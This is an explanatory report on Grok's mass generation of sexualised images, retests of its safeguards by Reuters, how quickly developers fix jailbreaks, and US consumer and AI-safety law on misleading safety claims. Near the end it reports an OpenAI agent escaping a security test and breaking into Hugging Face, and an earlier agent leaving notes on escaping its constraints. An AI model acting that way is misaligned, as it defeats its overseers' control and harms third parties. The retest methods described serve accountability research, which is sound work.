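- **The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH)**, which studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. It classified about 65% as sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children.
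- **AI Forensics** examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. According to Computer Weekly (2026), it found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire".

The groups used different definitions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. CCDH counted images of people in swimwear, for example. It also did not examine the original photos or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The separate count by the Times makes it hard to doubt that there were well over a million sexualised images, even for readers who may distrust CCDH's figures because Musk sued it in 2023 over its earlier research on X.

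CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise. The sample contained only 101 such images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports the estimate as "at least" 23,000 and calls all of the images child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the count does.

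### What X restricted and what it left open

On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone willing to pay could continue.

X announced a broader restriction on January 14. According to DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X also said it would block all users from generating such images in places where the images are illegal.

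Musk made stronger claims that day. Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* (2026) quotes him saying that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. If adversarial prompts got an unexpected result, he wrote, "we fix the bug immediately". CCDH's count doesn't directly contradict the first statement, which was about naked images that Musk himself knew of. The other two are absolute, so a single illegal image or one slow fix would contradict them.

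The January 14 restriction partly worked. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X's statement about editing had covered only "the Grok account", and the separate Grok app and website still produced sexual images in private. A reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress him in photos on the app, on the website (which didn't require an account) and in the chatbot interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

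Blocking new images also did not remove the old ones. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15. After X removed a post, people could still open the image at its direct address.

### Reuters' retests

Reuters carried out the most systematic public retest. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another, then asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told it that the person hadn't consented, and they did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Using their own photos let them test the safeguard without creating new victims. Nobody should run this kind of retest with images of children.

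In the first batch, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases (82%). In 31 of the 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. They ran a second batch on January 27 and 28, five days after first asking the companies for comment, and got sexualised images from 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate came from a change to Grok or from chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points worse to 32 points better, which is consistent with either explanation. But even the second batch implies a true rate of at least about half on prompts like these. Some prompts in the first batch may have reached Grok before the new restrictions had fully taken effect, but that can't explain the failures in the second batch two weeks later.

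Grok produced no sexualised image of the person in 24 of the 98 cases, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven. In others it gave an error, did not respond or showed somebody else. Counting all 24 as refusals would make the safeguard look better than it was. The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused all of them, so the behaviour was preventable.

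The retests are consistent with the literal wording of X's statement about the Grok account, which was producing far fewer sexualised images than before. But many people had taken the statement to mean that Grok would no longer undress real people without their consent, and the retests contradict that. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the companies did not answer questions about what they had changed between the two batches. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

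### Regulators and the present state

Some officials accepted the fix before anyone had tested it properly. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), called the measures "a welcome development" on January 15, but continued the investigation it had opened three days earlier. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

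Neither investigation has reached a decision. Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified users see pornography, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it had not yet issued a provisional finding. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the generation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because the law doesn't cover it. Ofcom therefore can't act on some of the products that X's January fix left out.

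Vergnolle says that the Commission's case was still open on December 3 and that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

Reporters kept finding sexualised images. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that explicit images and videos on Grok's website became unavailable after WIRED asked about them. Removing particular files is a limited fix because it doesn't stop users from making more.

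On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses them of misleading the public about the January changes and of failing to deal promptly with jailbreaks that users traded openly. SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, says it acted promptly whenever "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued. Grok may therefore be better protected than it was in January, but there is no good public evidence that the problem is fixed.

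### Who should publish how long fixes take

Outsiders could judge promises such as "we fix the bug immediately" much more easily if developers published how long their fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have their proposed clearinghouse publish these times. Until it exists, developers should do so, and someone outside the company should confirm that each serious flaw is fixed.

Regulators could require AI developers to report how quickly they fix flaws. X already sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how quickly it reviews complaints about hate and terrorist content. X met its agreed targets in the first report, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively it removes illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Reviewing a complaint quickly is easier than solving the problem, so AI developers should report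 the time until a retest confirms the fix.

The time to a fix depends heavily on which dates are used. xAI could say that it took two weeks to deal with Grok's images, from Musk's post on December 31 to the restriction on January 14. But at least one of Grok's products was still producing the images during Reuters' second batch, so a count that ended only when they stopped on all products would be longer. For Fable 5, the new classifier took nearly three weeks, but the public could use the old version for only about three days because Anthropic had suspended it. Developers should therefore publish both the time to a fix and the time users were exposed.

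Response times should also be counted from the day the developer received the report. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but this could still allow a long delay because Anthropic decides when it has confirmed the severity.

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious. A company that usually takes 30 days would tell attackers how long a new jailbreak is likely to stay useful. Pressure to work fast could also lead developers to block only the reported wording, or to block so much that the product becomes annoying to use. Some jailbreaks may never have a complete fix, and a developer that admits this could look worse than one that closes the report after a superficial change.

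Developers could manage most of these problems by publishing quarterly totals by severity, leaving out details of unfixed flaws, and reporting how many fixes later failed and how false positives changed. They should also publish the number of reports they received, because a company that makes reporting difficult will receive few reports and therefore record few slow fixes.

Lawsuits are harder to plan for. Virginia is suing Musk's companies partly for responding slowly, and the next state to sue could use published figures as evidence. That risk would discourage developers from publishing voluntarily, which is a good reason for regulators to require the same figures from all of them.

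## When a misleading safety statement breaks the law

Virginia's suit against Elon Musk's companies concerns what they told the public about Grok as well as the images Grok produced. A false safety claim isn't automatically illegal. An outsider can often show that a claim is wrong, but a regulator must also show that it was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. Some laws also require proof of what the company knew.

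### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It still uses the test for deception that it set out in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about a product (FTC, 2016). When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. States have similar laws, and according to the law firm Benesch, their attorneys general can apply them to AI without new legislation.

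The analysis starts with what the company claimed, which can include what it only implied. For example, Anthropic's claim that 1,000 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak was literally true, but it left out that the attacks targeted Opus 4.8, not Claude Fable 5. That omission would be material to a bank deciding whether to trust Fable 5, though probably not to someone who wanted help with a recipe. Anthropic did disclose the substitution in its system card, but the FTC has long warned that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. A regulator would still have a weak case. Nobody succeeded in the separate competition on Fable 5 itself, so the full story would have been almost as reassuring.

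Vague praise, or puffery, is usually legal even if it's undeserved. Lumen Learning's business law textbook gives "greatest" and "best" as examples, and contrasts them with words that have more precise meanings. A block rate or the result of a named test is clearly a factual claim. "Safe" is vague when a company applies it to a chatbot in general, but "safe for children" is close to a promise about particular dangers.

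Under the FTC's test, an advertisement can be deceptive even if the company did not know its claim was false. Fraud, by contrast, generally requires knowledge or at least recklessness. A chatbot's own mistakes are a separate matter, because a wrong answer about a polling place is not a statement by the developer about its product's accuracy.

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that under the draft, deliberate, undisclosed changes to factual answers could break the law, but technical errors and hallucinations would not automatically do so. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) notes that the FTC quoted AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they had promised. That approach would work equally well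 for safety claims.

The draft has little to do with safety, and the FTC has hardly tested it. In *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception is an ordinary case about a company that exaggerated how well its conversational AI tool could replace people.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to the largest AI developers, those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether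 they follow their own safety frameworks.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight
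- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The law therefore does not cover most of the claims that outsiders check, including those about election answers, flattery and sexualised images. It clearly covers claims about biological weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers claims about cybersecurity. If a criminal uses Fable 5 to find flaws and then attacks a company, a human is directing the attack, so a claim that Fable 5 blocks such use may not be about catastrophic risk. Claims about long tasks that an agent completes alone are more likely to be about catastrophic risk.

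The law excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion is stricter than Anthropic's severity scale, which compares a jailbroken model with other AI models as well as ordinary tools. A developer couldn't qualify for it just by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, but the developer could still argue that the added risk was too small to be material.

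The ban does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere belief is not enough if the company had no good reason for it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception while the bill was under discussion, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the higher revenue group, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

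Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so an outsider can send evidence but can't bring the case. The public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. But a misleading statement doesn't count as one, and the office is required to review only reports from developers.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

Within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI released the model in February and rated it "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research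 or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

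The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out this autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

If OpenAI's reading of its ambiguous framework was reasonable, SB 53's good-faith exception probably gives it a good defence for having said that it complied. The exception doesn't cover failing to follow a published framework, which is a separate violation. Whether OpenAI did comply depends on what the framework required. Clarifying a framework can also amount to changing it, and the law requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

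California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action had followed when Nolan reported the dispute. Even so, the complaint is a good model for outsiders. The Midas Project compared two documents that OpenAI had published, so it didn't need a jailbreak or special access.

### Cases brought by states

In 2024, Texas used its ordinary consumer law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The Longterm Wiki describes the settlement as the first state consumer-protection enforcement about AI. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

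A claim this precise is much easier to contradict than to support. If severe errors occurred once in 100,000 summaries, a hospital that checked 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of finding one and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding two. To support the claim at 95% confidence, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 independent summaries without finding a severe error.

Florida's case is much broader. On June 1, 2026, the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Florida Attorney General accused them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. According to the privacy group EPIC (2026), Florida alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The complaint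 cites the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of the shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

Florida still has to prove all this. The deaths don't by themselves show that a particular statement was deceptive, so the state would have to connect them to what OpenAI told customers. The alleged internal warnings could be stronger evidence, because a company can hardly claim an honest mistake if it called a product safe after its own staff warned that it wasn't. Florida also makes claims that don't depend on any statement, such as negligence and strict liability.

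PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation. A hundred violations at that rate would total $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. An old consumer law could therefore cost a developer much more than SB 53 if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

In August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI after one of its agents escaped from a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They said OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve evidence and to stop such tests until it showed it could run them responsibly. They did not identify a safety statement that the break-in contradicted, so the letter is a weak basis for a deception case, although consumer laws also ban unfair practices.

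SB 53 did not help in this case. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

### What a tester's evidence adds

Regulators can demand internal documents, but they can't go back and test a product as it was months ago. An outsider who kept good records can fill that gap. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented maker of the homework tutor Heron 3, had ignored the tester's report and gone on promising that Heron "will not write graded essays for pupils". The tester's records would help a regulator in four ways:

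| Evidence | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| Copy of the launch post, saved on March 1 | Larkfield was making the claim on the day of the test |
| Links to the conversations, with times | Heron wrote the essays while customers were relying on the claim |
| 6 successes in 20 tries, and 20 refusals of plain requests | The failure recurs, and the method gets past a working safeguard |
| The report of March 2, with any reply | Larkfield had received a warning by that date |

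The warning matters most if the company keeps making the claim. On March 1, Larkfield may honestly have believed that Heron refused all such requests. By June, it would have had a detailed report to the contrary for three months. The FTC's test doesn't require proof of knowledge, but such proof would help a regulator argue for a tougher penalty and would be important in a fraud case. It could also prevent a frontier developer from using SB 53's good-faith exception. The 15 attorneys general relied on a warning in a similar way when they wrote that OpenAI was "on notice" because an earlier agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints.

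Larkfield could reply that any reasonable parent knows a clever pupil can trick software, and that Heron did refuse every plain request. That would be a good defence for many products, but it is a poor one for a homework tutor because the promise is about pupils who want to cheat. The regulator would still need evidence, which a tester can rarely supply, that the promise affected parents' or schools' decisions. That evidence might come from a survey or from Larkfield's sales material.

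One jailbreak is seldom enough to prove that a claim was false, since most claims are about rates, comparisons or past tests. A jailbreak found in July also doesn't show that a statement made in June was unreasonable at the time. The strongest cases against developers will therefore involve absolute promises, wrong figures or claims that a company repeated after a warning.

Testers should send such evidence to the attorney general of a state where customers relied on the claim, and leave out any working attack method. They should also say which other explanations they haven't ruled out, since the company's lawyers will look for them.

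### Other laws and the federal challenge

SB 53 is still in force. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government power to check their claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation, which is one reason good evidence from outsiders could be valuable to the state.

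New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that all three ban materially false or misleading statements. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their frameworks, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report.

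The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three laws together bring the US surprisingly close to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving misleading information in response to its requests. EU consumer law, rather than this rule, covers misleading statements to customers.

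The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled. KPMG wrote in August that it was unclear whether the government would challenge the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

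Congress could limit state AI laws more than an executive order could. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Whether SB 53 survives in whole or in part therefore depends on the final wording. The bill would not affect generally applicable laws, so ordinary rules against deceptive advertising are probably a safer long-term basis for a complaint.

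### How liability affects openness

A company that could be sued over a misleading claim has a good reason to add qualifiers, as xAI did when it limited its claim about Grok 4.20 to chat mode. It also has a reason to avoid publishing exact failure rates, which can turn out to be wrong, and to use vague claims such as "our most trusted model yet", which are almost impossible to disprove. Consumer law on its own therefore discourages the precise claims that outsiders can check.

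SB 53 reduces this problem by making complete silence illegal too. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law encourages further detail but doesn't require it, so a cautious company could still leave out figures such as testers' hours. Anthropic has shown little sign of this so far. Five months after the law took effect, it published a very detailed system card for Fable 5. But one company's card is limited evidence, and interviews and blog posts may become more guarded without anyone noticing.

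The effect on jailbreak reports is more worrying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of negligence suits may keep developers from answering them. An ignored report still exists, but staff who never investigate it won't write an internal memo confirming that the tester was right. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but not to reply.

One way to reduce the fear is to limit liability, as an Illinois bill, SB 3444, tried to do. According to PPC Land, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on February 4, 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that it would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, even through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia,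 2026) describes the protection as applying only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

OpenAI supported the bill, then retreated from that support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Both rivals have a stake in how the law treats them, so neither position settles whether the bill was a good idea.

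The bill had some merit, because a developer that expects protection in return for publishing its tests has a reason to publish more. But the protection would have covered ordinary carelessness, including careless handling of a dangerous flaw, and so would have removed much of the financial pressure to prevent the worst accidents. It could also have made the reporting problem worse by giving developers even more reason not to read reports of dangers. The bill would not have protected a company that was reckless, and ignoring a known danger looks more reckless than never learning of it.

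The law Illinois passed in mid-2026 is much closer to California's, and KPMG's summary of it mentions no such shield. A better way to encourage openness would be to give companies legal credit for responding to reports instead of shielding them from liability for harm. Courts and regulators could count a prompt investigation in the company's favour. They could also treat a report as a warning from the day it arrives, whether or not anyone answers it, so that a developer would gain no legal advantage by ignoring a tester. If companies promised in their safety frameworks to investigate outside reports, the Illinois auditors could check how they respond.
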